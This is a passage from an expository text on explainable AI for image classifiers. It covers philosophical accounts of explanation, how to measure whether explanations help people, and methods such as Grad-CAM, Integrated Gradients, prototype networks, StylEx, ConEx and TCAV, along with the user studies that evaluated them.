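Philosophers of science have traditionally required every statement in an explanation to be true, a condition called factivity. Páez thinks that explanations of opaque models usually cannot meet it, and suggests aiming for understanding instead. Scientists often reach understanding through models that are literally false, such as the frictionless slope a physics teacher uses to explain a sliding block. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls these devices "felicitous falsehoods", and Páez counts simplified models of neural networks among them. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* uses a similar argument to defend LIME.

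Páez overstates the difficulty when he claims that a network's failures cannot be traced to particular paths inside it. One of his reasons is that training involves chance, but a trained classifier can usually repeat the same calculation exactly. One experiment reduced a network's reliance on backgrounds by refitting only its last layer, which traced much of that fault to that layer's weights.

His argument about simplification is stronger, because any explanation short enough to read must leave something out. The teacher's slope is harmless because friction makes little difference to the lesson. But a simple model that uses only wings and hair might agree with a bee classifier on 95% of photographs. If the other 5% are the photographs without flowers, the simple model leaves out the effect of flowers, which is what an engineer needs to know about. Whether a falsehood is felicitous depends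 on the question, and can't be judged from the overall rate of agreement alone.

### Good for whom, and for what

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. On their account, a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give them information that lets them draw the inferences they need for that purpose. They say that whether one system is more explainable than another is not well defined without an audience and a purpose.

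The idea that a good explanation depends on who wants it and why comes from explanations in general. A cheetah can run at up to 120 km/h because of its muscles and metabolism, because it hunts fast prey, or because of the series of species from which it descends. All three explanations are correct, but a vet and an ecologist will want different ones. Understanding varies in the same way. A man may truthfully say that he understands his fridge when he only wants to keep food fresh, and that he doesn't when it breaks down.

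The list of weights is a poor explanation because someone can know every weight and still be unable to draw inferences from them. Similarly, someone who has memorised a textbook on computers does not understand computers if they cannot work out that a machine stopped because its hard disk broke. The scanner pattern is a good explanation for an engineer but a poor one for a doctor because the engineer can infer more from it.

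Nyrup and Robinson describe a project in which researchers built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant to support. A method for explaining single predictions would not have provided this information. The clinicians were not interested in what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause.

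A critic could object that the definition counts anything that serves someone's purpose as a good explanation, even a comforting lie. Nyrup and Robinson reply that people can use explanations to mislead only because explanations are normally meant to improve understanding, much as lying depends on most assertions being honest. Their definition also requires the audience to draw inferences competently, and a false explanation will tend to undermine those inferences.

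The choice of purpose is a harder problem. On this account, the people discussing whether a system is explainable set the purpose, and they may not be the people who receive the explanation. A hospital manager who wants doctors to adopt a system and a patient who wants to challenge its result can disagree about whether it is explainable without either being mistaken. The framework exposes this disagreement but gives no way to resolve it.

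Jacovi and colleagues also start from the recipient, but they judge an explanation by what she comes to believe about the model. The explanation succeeds if her beliefs are coherent, meaning that the model's further behaviour does not contradict them. It helps if the explanation is true of the model, but their definition does not require this.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that people understand a model's behaviour through a story with several parts: something in the picture led the network to represent it in a certain way, that representation led to the output, and a different picture would have led to a different result. Common methods supply only some of these parts. A heatmap shows which part of the picture mattered but not how the network represented it. A concept such as "whiskers" indicates what the network represented but not what in the picture led to that representation, and Jacovi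 and colleagues think explanations in sentences have the same gap. People fill in whatever is missing, often by imagining what they would have thought themselves.

The same explanation can lead people to different conclusions. Suppose a program labels a cat "carnivore" and offers a training photograph of a tiger as the explanation. The viewer may conclude that the program based the label on the cat's resemblance to a tiger. If the program labels a lion "not a carnivore" and offers the same photograph, she may conclude that the label depended on stripes.

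An explanation's coherence depends on how hard anyone has looked for a contradiction. The whisker explanation seems coherent until somebody tests the network on images of grass. Jacovi and colleagues accept this limitation and leave it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is enough. A modest search may be enough for a classifier that will stay in one clinic, but a developer who plans to use it elsewhere would be wise to search further. Jacovi and colleagues also recommend letting people question the model, so that a viewer could erase the whiskers and see whether the label changed.

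### How to measure the merits

Researchers usually test faithfulness without involving people, by changing whatever the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes as it should. Several such tests exist for heatmaps, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a method can pass one and fail another because the tests measure slightly different things. People's ratings are enough to measure plausibility and acceptance, but measuring the remaining merits requires giving people a task.

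#### Predicting the output

To measure simulatability, an experimenter asks people to predict the model's output before and after they study some explanations. Suppose a classifier labels insects "bee" or "fly" and is right on 80 of 100 new photographs. The volunteers can identify every insect correctly. Without an explanation, they assume that the classifier will be right too, so they predict its label correctly for 80 photographs and miss all 20 errors.

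The volunteers then study explanations for other photographs, which show that flowers raise the bee score. They return to the 100 photographs and take the flowers into account.

| Photographs | Correct predictions without explanations | Correct predictions with explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 that the classifier labels correctly | 80 | 76 | −4 |
| 20 that it labels wrongly | 0 | 14 | +14 |
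| All 100 | 80 | 90 | +10 |

The simulatability gain is 90% − 80% = 10 percentage points, half of the 20 points available. All of the gain comes from photographs that the classifier mislabels. If the experimenter had used only photographs that the classifier labels correctly, the same explanations would have seemed harmful, because they would have lowered the score from 100% to 95%. An explanation that mentioned four wings and a hairy body would have produced no gain, since the volunteers were already predicting the true label.

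A real experiment would need a comparison group that saw the same photographs and labels without explanations, because people can learn how a model behaves from its answers alone. The test photographs must also come without explanations, because a phrase such as "because of its bee-like wings" would reveal the label.

A gain in how well volunteers predict the classifier's output does not prove that the explanation is faithful. If most of the flowers are yellow, volunteers who believe that the classifier responds to yellow will do nearly as well as those who know that it responds to flowers. But those who believe it responds to yellow will predict incorrectly when they see a fly on a yellow wall.

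#### Spotting errors and relying on the model

In an error-spotting test, people see the label and the explanation and say whether the label is wrong. The experimenter has to count false alarms as well as errors caught, since someone who rejects every label will catch every error. People must not know the right answer in advance, so the test suits images they find hard to classify themselves.

Tests of reliance measure whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose a doctor uses a two-label classifier on 100 scans, and it is right on 80. Without explanations, she follows 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. She therefore accepts 56 right answers and overrules 6 wrong ones, for 62 correct decisions. With explanations, she follows 90% of both kinds, so she accepts 72 right answers and overrules 2 wrong ones, for 74 correct decisions.

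The explanations have raised her accuracy by 12 points by making her more trusting, not by helping her tell right answers from wrong ones. She would have scored 80 by accepting every answer. A developer might well advertise the gain, so experimenters need to report separately how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones.

A better explanation may not increase trust. Páez observes that trusting a model involves deciding to act on its output, which depends on a person's goals and how much risk they will accept. Two doctors who understand an explanation equally well can therefore differ on whether to act on the model's output.

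#### Carrying the lesson to new images

The strictest version of these tests uses images that differ from those in the explanations, such as scans from another hospital or insects on plain backgrounds. People who know about the flowers should still succeed on these images, unlike people who have learned only that yellow goes with "bee".

An experimenter can also ask people to label new images themselves, but this measures what they have learned about bees rather than about the model. People given the entomologist's explanation would do well on this test however the network classified the images. The chick-sexing sheet described earlier greatly improved novices' scores, but Biederman and Shiffrar tested them on the same 18 pictures before and after, so the experiment did not show how well the rule worked on new ones.

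### What researchers test in practice

A July 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues shows which of these merits researchers try to measure. They took papers from six editions of three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, between 2023 and 2025. They searched the abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the matching nouns, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining models, which left 617.

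The same language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. On average across the conferences, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a study with human users. The figure for user studies ranged only from 9% to 11%, while the figure for faithfulness ranged from 49% to 63%. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 11% formally defined what they meant by explaining or interpreting a model.

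To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). This is a small sample of more than 12,000 answers, with little more than one check for each of the 20 questions, and the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The search would also have missed papers on heatmaps whose abstracts used none of the chosen words. Still, errors of this size are unlikely to explain the gap between 56% and 11%, which is wide and appeared at every conference.

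The survey counted the tests that papers claimed and did not judge their quality. A study in which 20 students rated how much they liked a heatmap would count as a user study, so the share of papers that measured whether explanations help people perform a task may be well below 11%. However, the main sample left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In a smaller check of 79 papers from CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, 19% claimed a user study and 62% claimed a faithfulness test.

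Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to measure whether explanations improve people's performance on a task, instead of whether people find them plausible or satisfying. Because studies with people are slow and expensive, they suggest supplementing them with cheaper automatic scores, after checking that a score predicts how well people do on the task. They do not think these scores can fully replace studies with people.

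They also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations. Twenty-six said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, though people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Fifteen said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. When asked how they had judged whether their explanations were correct, 12 mentioned a quantitative measure and 4 a user study. The most common answer, from 15 people, was that they had compared the explanations with expert knowledge. Another 5 had not checked, but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. Both habits favour plausible explanations over faithful ones, and could lead people to reject a correct explanation such as the watermark, which no expert on horses would have named.

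## Heatmaps, example images and altered images

Heimer Carlson, the chick sexer, showed Biederman and Shiffrar where to look by circling part of each picture. People who cannot describe what they see often teach this way, by pointing at something, fetching another specimen for comparison, or changing one thing and letting the learner watch the effect.

Researchers have turned all of these habits into ways of explaining an image classifier. Heatmaps highlight part of the picture. Example-based methods show training pictures that the network treats as similar to the new one. Other methods alter the picture until the label changes. These explanations don't need a name for the property that mattered, which helps when none exists, but they leave the viewer to work out what the property is.

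### Computing a heatmap

The simplest way to make a heatmap is to cover one patch of the picture at a time, run the network again, and record how much the class score falls. This method, called occlusion, is slow because the network has to run once for every patch. Most other methods use gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to a number in the network is how fast the score would change if that number changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the numbers.

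*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced what became the standard method for convolutional networks. It uses the last convolutional layer, whose activations form a stack of coarse grids called feature maps (14 by 14 in the network VGG, for example). Each map holds one filter's activations at every location, so a filter that responds to petals produces high numbers wherever there are petals.

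The user picks a class, such as "bee". The program computes the gradient of the bee score y with respect to every number in every map, and averages the gradients over the Z locations in each map to get that map's weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of map k in row i and column j. The program then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, and replaces negative totals with zero:

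L(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ(i, j))

Finally, it enlarges L to the size of the photograph and lays it on top as colours.

Suppose a very small network has three maps with four locations each, and the photograph shows a bee at the top right and a flower at the bottom left. The gradients for map 2 are 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, so its weight is 1.0. The other two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.5.

| Part of the photograph | Map 1 (weight 0.5) | Map 2 (weight 1.0) | Map 3 (weight −0.5) | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
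|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left: leaves | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Top right: bee | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bottom left: flower | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Bottom right: edge of flower | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The flower gets the highest value, so an engineer who sees this heatmap has good reason to test the classifier on bees without flowers. The heatmap would not show her that the leaves lowered the bee score, because the last step changes their −1.0 to zero, the same value an irrelevant region would get.

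Grad-CAM gives a different heatmap for each class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "tiger cat" marks the cat and the one for "boxer" marks the dog. Some older methods produced nearly the same picture for both classes.

#### Integrated Gradients

Other methods give a value to every pixel. The best known is Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). The paper illustrates a fault in plain gradients with a network that has one input, x, and the output f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so an explanation based on the gradient gives x a value of zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. A real network's output for a class can flatten in the same way once the image contains plenty of evidence for that class.

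Their remedy is to start from a baseline, usually a black image, and blend it gradually into the photograph, adding up the gradients on the way. The value for pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

where x is the photograph, b is the baseline, F is the network's output for the class, and t runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all photograph). In the example with one input, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5 and the result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. For a real network, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

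The values for all the pixels always add up to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline, but that total can be divided in more than one way. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the first input rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while a rival method from economics gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective. They argued that their method was the only one of its kind to meet certain axioms. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved new versions for a defined class of methods.

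The axioms do not specify which baseline to use, and the choice affects which pixels get credit. With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the black spots on a ladybird would get no credit even if the classifier depended on them.

### Does the heatmap depend on the model?

A heatmap that outlines a bird looks convincing because a person would also look at the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that some heatmaps are strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has no access to the classifier. They proposed two tests that a heatmap method should pass before anyone relies on it.

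One test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. The network soon stops recognising anything, so a heatmap that reflected what the network had learned should change. The other test trains a new network on the same pictures with their labels shuffled. This network can only memorise the labels and does no better than guessing on new pictures, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained network. If an explanation of CT scans stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

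Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by Grad-CAM's output. Both methods' heatmaps stayed the same no matter how many of the network's weights Adebayo and colleagues randomised.

In the Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the outline of a junco, a small bird, remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights, although the pattern of positive and negative values stopped matching the original almost at once. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, which keeps the photograph visible in the heatmap. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake such a heatmap for a real explanation.

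The failure of Guided Grad-CAM matters because the part that failed was meant to show why a network chose its label. Selvaraju and colleagues added Guided Backpropagation because Grad-CAM could find the cat in a photograph without making clear why the network called it a "tiger cat". Guided Backpropagation brought out details such as stripes and pointed ears, but it did not depend on the learned weights. They had also reported that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. That finding and the failure can both be true if the two networks differ in design as well as in what they have learned.

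*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the pictures. In its tests, each picture contained several objects, and the network was trained to label only one of them, for example the digit and not the shape beside it. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both marked the right object and passed the test. With an ordinary photograph of one object in the middle, the heatmap may stay the same after the weights are randomized because there is little else to mark.

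Passing the test doesn't prove much either. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to heatmaps from a vision transformer called HiT and took the low similarity after randomisation to suggest that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a method that used the weights to pick an arbitrary spot would also produce a different heatmap when the weights changed. A method that passes in one setting may also fail in another. The survey *xAI-CV*, by Nguyen and colleagues, cites work on chest X-rays in which Grad-CAM and similar methods often fell short on reproducibility or sensitivity to the weights.

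### Where, but not what

A heatmap that correctly marks a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network is responding to their shape, their colour, the texture of the fur or the contrast with the sky, because all of these are in the same place. Carlson's circles had the same limitation. Biederman and Shiffrar had to compare what was inside the circles to find the rule, and people who look at heatmaps have to compare the marked areas in the same way.

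Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's labels. They collected data from 1,150 people online, and the three main experiments use data from 723 who passed the screening. Each person studied five pictures with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new pictures, and did this three times. Some people saw a heatmap with each picture they studied, but nobody saw one during the tests. For each set of pictures, about 30 people tried each of six heatmap methods. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps of whatever stood out in the photograph, regardless of the classifier.

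One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow or grass in the background. Another sorted the leaves of two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third, a ResNet-50, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the dogs and the foxes, half of the pictures were ones the classifier got wrong, so people could not succeed just by naming the animal. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the third round. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many copies of the picture with random noise added.

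| Heatmap during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

Grad-CAM helped a great deal with the huskies and wolves. With the three rounds combined, SmoothGrad was reliably better than no heatmap for the dogs and the leaves, but none of the six methods was reliably better than no heatmap for the foxes.

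Faithfulness is usually measured by how fast the class score falls as a program removes the marked pixels. This measure did not explain these differences. Methods that did well on it were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less so. Colin and colleagues found that a better predictor was how much the marked regions of the two classes looked alike. Snow looks different from grass, so a person who knows where the classifier's evidence lies also knows what it is. But foxes' ears look much alike, and a person who knows that the classifier relies on them still has to discover which of their features matter.

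Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on three sets of pictures that differed in many other ways. The fox pictures may have been harder because the classifier followed no rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples.

### Explaining by example

A program can classify a picture by finding the closest pictures in its training set, much as chick sexers match some birds to types they remember. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes such a classifier. It represents each picture by 2,048 activations from near the end of a ResNet-50, ranks the training pictures by how close their activations are to the new picture's, and returns the most common label among the nearest 20. The user sees up to five of the nearest pictures with that label.

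This classifier was 74.8% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Its examples are the neighbours that determined the label. If a program looks up similar pictures only after an ordinary network has answered, those pictures may not have influenced the answer.

Even when the examples did decide the label, the viewer does not know how they resemble the new picture. The classifier labelled a picture of an ibex, a wild goat, "parachute" because the nearest pictures showed parachutes among clouds in a blue sky. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen therefore built two classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that also compare parts of pictures. Both cut each picture into 49 patches, re-rank the 50 nearest training pictures by their five best-matching pairs of patches, and draw boxes around those patches. CHM-Corr labelled the ibex correctly, and most of its boxes were on the animal.

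In another experiment, CHM-Corr had to use five body parts that appear in bird guides, such as the beak and tail, instead of choosing its own patches. Accuracy on 200 bird species fell from 83.3% to 81.5%, and using 10 or 15 parts did not bring it back to 83.3%. The patches that CHM-Corr chose evidently held information that the named parts lacked, though some of that information may have come from the background.

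#### Prototype networks

A prototype network learns a limited set of example patches during training and classifies new pictures by comparison with them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, and compared its reasoning to the way ornithologists and physicians explain difficult cases. It works as follows, according to *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020):

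1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid, with a list of activations for each location.
2. Each prototype is also a list of numbers. The program computes the squared distance between the prototype and the activations at every location in the grid.
3. It converts the distance at the best-matching location into a similarity score, which is higher when the distance is smaller.
4. For each class, it multiplies the similarity scores by weights learned in training and adds up the results. The class with the highest total gives the label.

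To show a prototype to a person, the program finds the nearest patch in the training pictures. A birdwatcher can then see which part of the new bird matched which part of an earlier one, and how much the match added to the score. If two prototypes for a species have similarity scores of 3 and 2 and weights of 1.0 and 0.5, they add 3 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 points to that species' score. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to an ordinary network's. The training pictures are labeled only with the species, not with the position of the wings or beak, so a prototype can lie on the background instead of the bird.

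The arithmetic after step 3 is easy to check, but everything before it depends on distances between activations. Two patches can be close by this measure without looking alike to a person, or they can look alike in a way that did not affect the distance. For example, a birdwatcher who sees two striped bellies will assume that the network matched the stripes, when it may have matched the colour.

There is some evidence that the network's similarity scores don't match the similarity people see. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review, notes that noise and traces of JPEG compression, which people often overlook, can corrupt ProtoPNet's similarity scores. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate how alike the matched patches were. For ProtoTree, a related network with a prototype at each branch of a decision tree, they found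 almost no correlation (0.06) between people's ratings and the network's scores. For ProtoPNet they found no statistically significant relationship, but that analysis was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

### Altering the picture until the label changes

A person who suspects that a classifier relies on flowers can paint out the flower and run the network again. Without a suspicion, it is harder to know what to change. A computer can search for the smallest pixel change that flips the label, but the result usually looks like faint noise or no change at all, because networks respond to patterns that people cannot see. The altered image is useful as an explanation only if the search is limited to images that look like real photographs.

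StylEx, a method that Oran Lang and colleagues at Google published in 2021, alters images with a generator, a network that draws pictures from a list of numbers. An encoder compresses each photograph into such a list, and the generator learns to redraw the photograph from it. Training penalises both networks if the classifier responds differently to the original and the redrawn picture, so the generator has to keep whatever the classifier responds to, including details that an ordinary generator might drop.

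The generator has many internal settings, each controlling some aspect of how the picture looks. A program changes them one at a time in many pictures, records how much the classifier's output changes, and keeps the settings with the greatest effect. For a particular photograph, the program adjusts one or a few of these settings until the label changes, and shows the user the pictures before and after.

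Budding's imaginary network for cats and dogs, which might use either ears or pupils, shows what an altered image adds to a heatmap. A heatmap that marks the eyes doesn't show whether the network responds to slit pupils or green irises. If making the pupils round and changing nothing else turns "cat" into "dog", the viewer knows that pupil shape affects the label of this picture. Altered images can also show whether the label depends on a property with no particular location, such as the colour of the light. They can do the same for something missing from the photograph, such as a collar, which a heatmap cannot mark.

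Altered images can mislead too. A generator learns from photographs in which some properties usually occur together, so a setting that opens a dog's mouth may also show its tongue, and the viewer will not know which change affected the classification. Altered images also cannot reveal a cue that people are unable to see. If a classifier relied on a slight brightening of every tenth pixel, as in the earlier hospital scanner example, the images before and after would look the same.

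There is little evidence yet that altered pictures help people. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers who used artificial pictures, so they knew exactly which properties influenced the classifier. People shown altered pictures or explanations based on concepts were no better at identifying those properties than people shown no explanation. The experiment did not test StylEx, and artificial pictures may lack the familiar details that make a change in a face or an animal easy to see.

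### Judging whether the label is right

Kim and colleagues tested how well several kinds of explanation help people decide whether to believe a classifier, in 19 small studies with 50 online participants each. They compared Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and BagNet. BagNet scores small regions of an image separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows exactly how much each region contributed to the total. The images came from ImageNet and a set of 200 bird species. In most of the studies, they hid the class names so that participants would rely on the explanations rather than on what they already knew.

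In one task, people saw the explanation for a single prediction and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions about birds and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With ProtoPNet, the figures were 73.2% and 53.6%. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust wrong predictions. But no group did the task without explanations, because with the class names hidden, that group would have had nothing to judge. So people may tend to answer that a computer is right even without an explanation.

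In the main task, people saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct class. When the network had classified the bird correctly, they succeeded 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. The figures for Grad-CAM and BagNet fell to 26.4% and 32.0% when the network had been wrong, which is when people most needed help.

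BagNet's results show that an explanation can be faithful and still be hard to read. People only needed to pick the heatmap with the most red to identify the class BagNet had chosen. They did so for 50.4% of the birds it had classified correctly and 30.0% of the birds it had misclassified.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that HIVE treated prototype networks unfairly. Kim and colleagues grouped the prototypes by class and hid the similarity values, although the networks don't reach an answer that way. They also relied on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which vary a lot from person to person. They had simplified the explanations because people in trials found the full versions too much to handle. Their ProtoTree had 511 branching points, and participants judged only the last two on the path. The results for the prototype networks are therefore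 best read as a test of simplified versions.

Participants still wanted explanations. On average, they said they would choose a classifier without explanations only if it were at least 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as naming birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. They rated their own understanding lower after learning how they had scored.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen ran a larger study with 709 people, about 60 in each group. Each person saw 30 pictures, each with a label and the classifier's confidence. Most groups also saw an explanation. People said whether each label was right, and about half of the labels were wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

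| Explanation | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 81.6 | 65.5 |
| Nearest training pictures | 75.8 | 64.8 |
| EMD-Corr, with boxes around matching patches | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| CHM-Corr, with boxes around matching patches | 77.2 | 69.7 |
| The same CHM-Corr pictures without boxes | 77.6 | 65.7 |

On ImageNet, where most people already know the objects, the group with no explanations did best. The groups saw different pictures because each classifier makes different mistakes, so the pictures may account for some of that gap. Comparing CHM-Corr with and without boxes avoids this problem. The boxes added four percentage points for birds and nothing for ImageNet. Drawing attention to the matching parts seems to help people who don't already know what to look for, as it did with the chicks.

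The bird results also show that whether explanations help depends on the share of labels that are wrong. CHM-Corr users rejected 53.5% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.2% for people without explanations and 33.2% for people who saw only the nearest pictures. But they accepted 86.0% of the right labels, compared with 89.9% for people without explanations. These classifiers are right about 85% of the time on birds. At that rate, if people behaved as they did in the study, CHM-Corr users would judge about 81 labels in 100 correctly and people without explanations about 83. Accepting every label would give 85. CHM-Corr's explanations would therefore be useful mainly where accepting a wrong label does more harm than rejecting a right one.

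Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen also calculated the accuracy if the classifier labelled the pictures it was most confident about and people judged the rest. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy from 85.8% to 87.9% on average. The ordinary ResNet-50 gained as much as CHM-Corr, so the benefit came from dividing the work, not from the explanations. On birds, the average gain was 0.02 percentage points.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

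Grad-CAM suits convolutional networks better than vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. In a 2025 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe how researchers have turned to attention, the numbers that control how much a transformer mixes each image patch with the others. Attention alone can be misleading, so later methods combine it with gradients. In one study of collapsed lungs on X-rays, attention-based heatmaps matched the abnormal regions better than Grad-CAM heatmaps did, and doctors rated them higher. Both results suggest that the attention-based heatmaps are more plausible pictures of the disease, but neither measures whether they are faithful to the network.

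*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) tries to show what a heatmap has marked by naming the regions. A language model suggests features for each class, such as a hornbill's yellow beak, and a second program finds them in training pictures. For each feature, ConEx uses these examples to compute a concept vector, which is a direction in the network's activations. Given a new photograph, it makes a heatmap for each concept and adds the heatmaps together, weighting each by how far the probability of the class falls when ConEx blanks out that concept's region.

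ConEx did well on automatic tests of faithfulness. One test, FunnyBirds, uses computer-drawn birds with removable parts, so researchers can measure how much each part matters to the classifier. ConEx scored 0.64 for marking only the parts that mattered, compared with 0.56 for Grad-CAM and 0.61 for the best of the other methods. It also scored best on the pixel-removal test, but measures of that kind did not predict usefulness in the experiments with huskies, leaves and foxes.

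Elisha and colleagues also tested ConEx on 58 people, each of whom saw 15 examples from ConEx and two older concept methods, ACE and MCD. For each example, they saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five in the same class. They were right 72.1% of the time with ConEx, 58.5% with ACE and 34.3% with MCD. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. ConEx's concepts are therefore easier to recognise and tell apart than those of the older methods. The participants did not have to predict the classifier's labels or spot its errors, and none of them worked with a plain heatmap, so nobody yet knows whether a named region would have helped with the foxes. ConEx also cannot yet draw heatmaps for vision transformers, for which it provides only concept vectors and explanations of whole classes.

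## Finding human concepts inside a trained classifier

An engineer who sees a heatmap over a fox's ears still has to guess whether the classifier responded to their shape or their colour. She can test a guess using the network's activations. If pictures of black things produce activations that other pictures don't, the difference gives her a direction for "black". She can then calculate whether moving the fox's activations in that direction would raise the "red fox" score. Such an explanation uses words people already know and can cover a whole class instead of one photograph. It can fail if the direction doesn't match the word or the network doesn't use the direction as the explanation implies.

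### What counts as a concept

Researchers use the word loosely. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, quote a definition that admits any colour, object or idea, and sort the concepts in the research literature into four types:

- symbolic concepts, which people define in advance, such as "beak"
- unsupervised concept bases, which are groups of pictures with similar activations that nobody has named
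- prototypes, such as the example patches that ProtoPNet learns
- textual concepts, which are short descriptions of a class, usually from a language model

In one survey, prototypes and textual concepts appear only in classifiers designed around them. Researchers explain existing classifiers with symbolic concepts, or they let a program find groups to use as concepts.

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) think a concept is hard to define precisely, and list three conditions instead in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. A concept is meaningful if an example of it makes sense on its own and different people understand it similarly, which rules out single pixels. It is coherent if its examples look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts. It is important if the network needs it to predict the class correctly. They mention background colour as something unimportant,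 but by their definition it would be important for a classifier that relies on backgrounds.

Researchers can check meaningfulness and coherency by showing pictures to people. To check importance, they have to experiment on the network.

### Testing a concept that somebody has chosen

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Been Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. An engineer can use it to test, for example, whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" label.

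1. She collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. They need not come from the network's training set, and 30 pictures of a concept are sometimes enough.
2. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer.
3. A program fits a linear separator, which is a flat boundary with the striped pictures' activations on one side and the random pictures' on the other. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side, with a length of 1.
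4. For each zebra photograph, the program calculates how fast the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction v. This is the directional derivative, S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations.
5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

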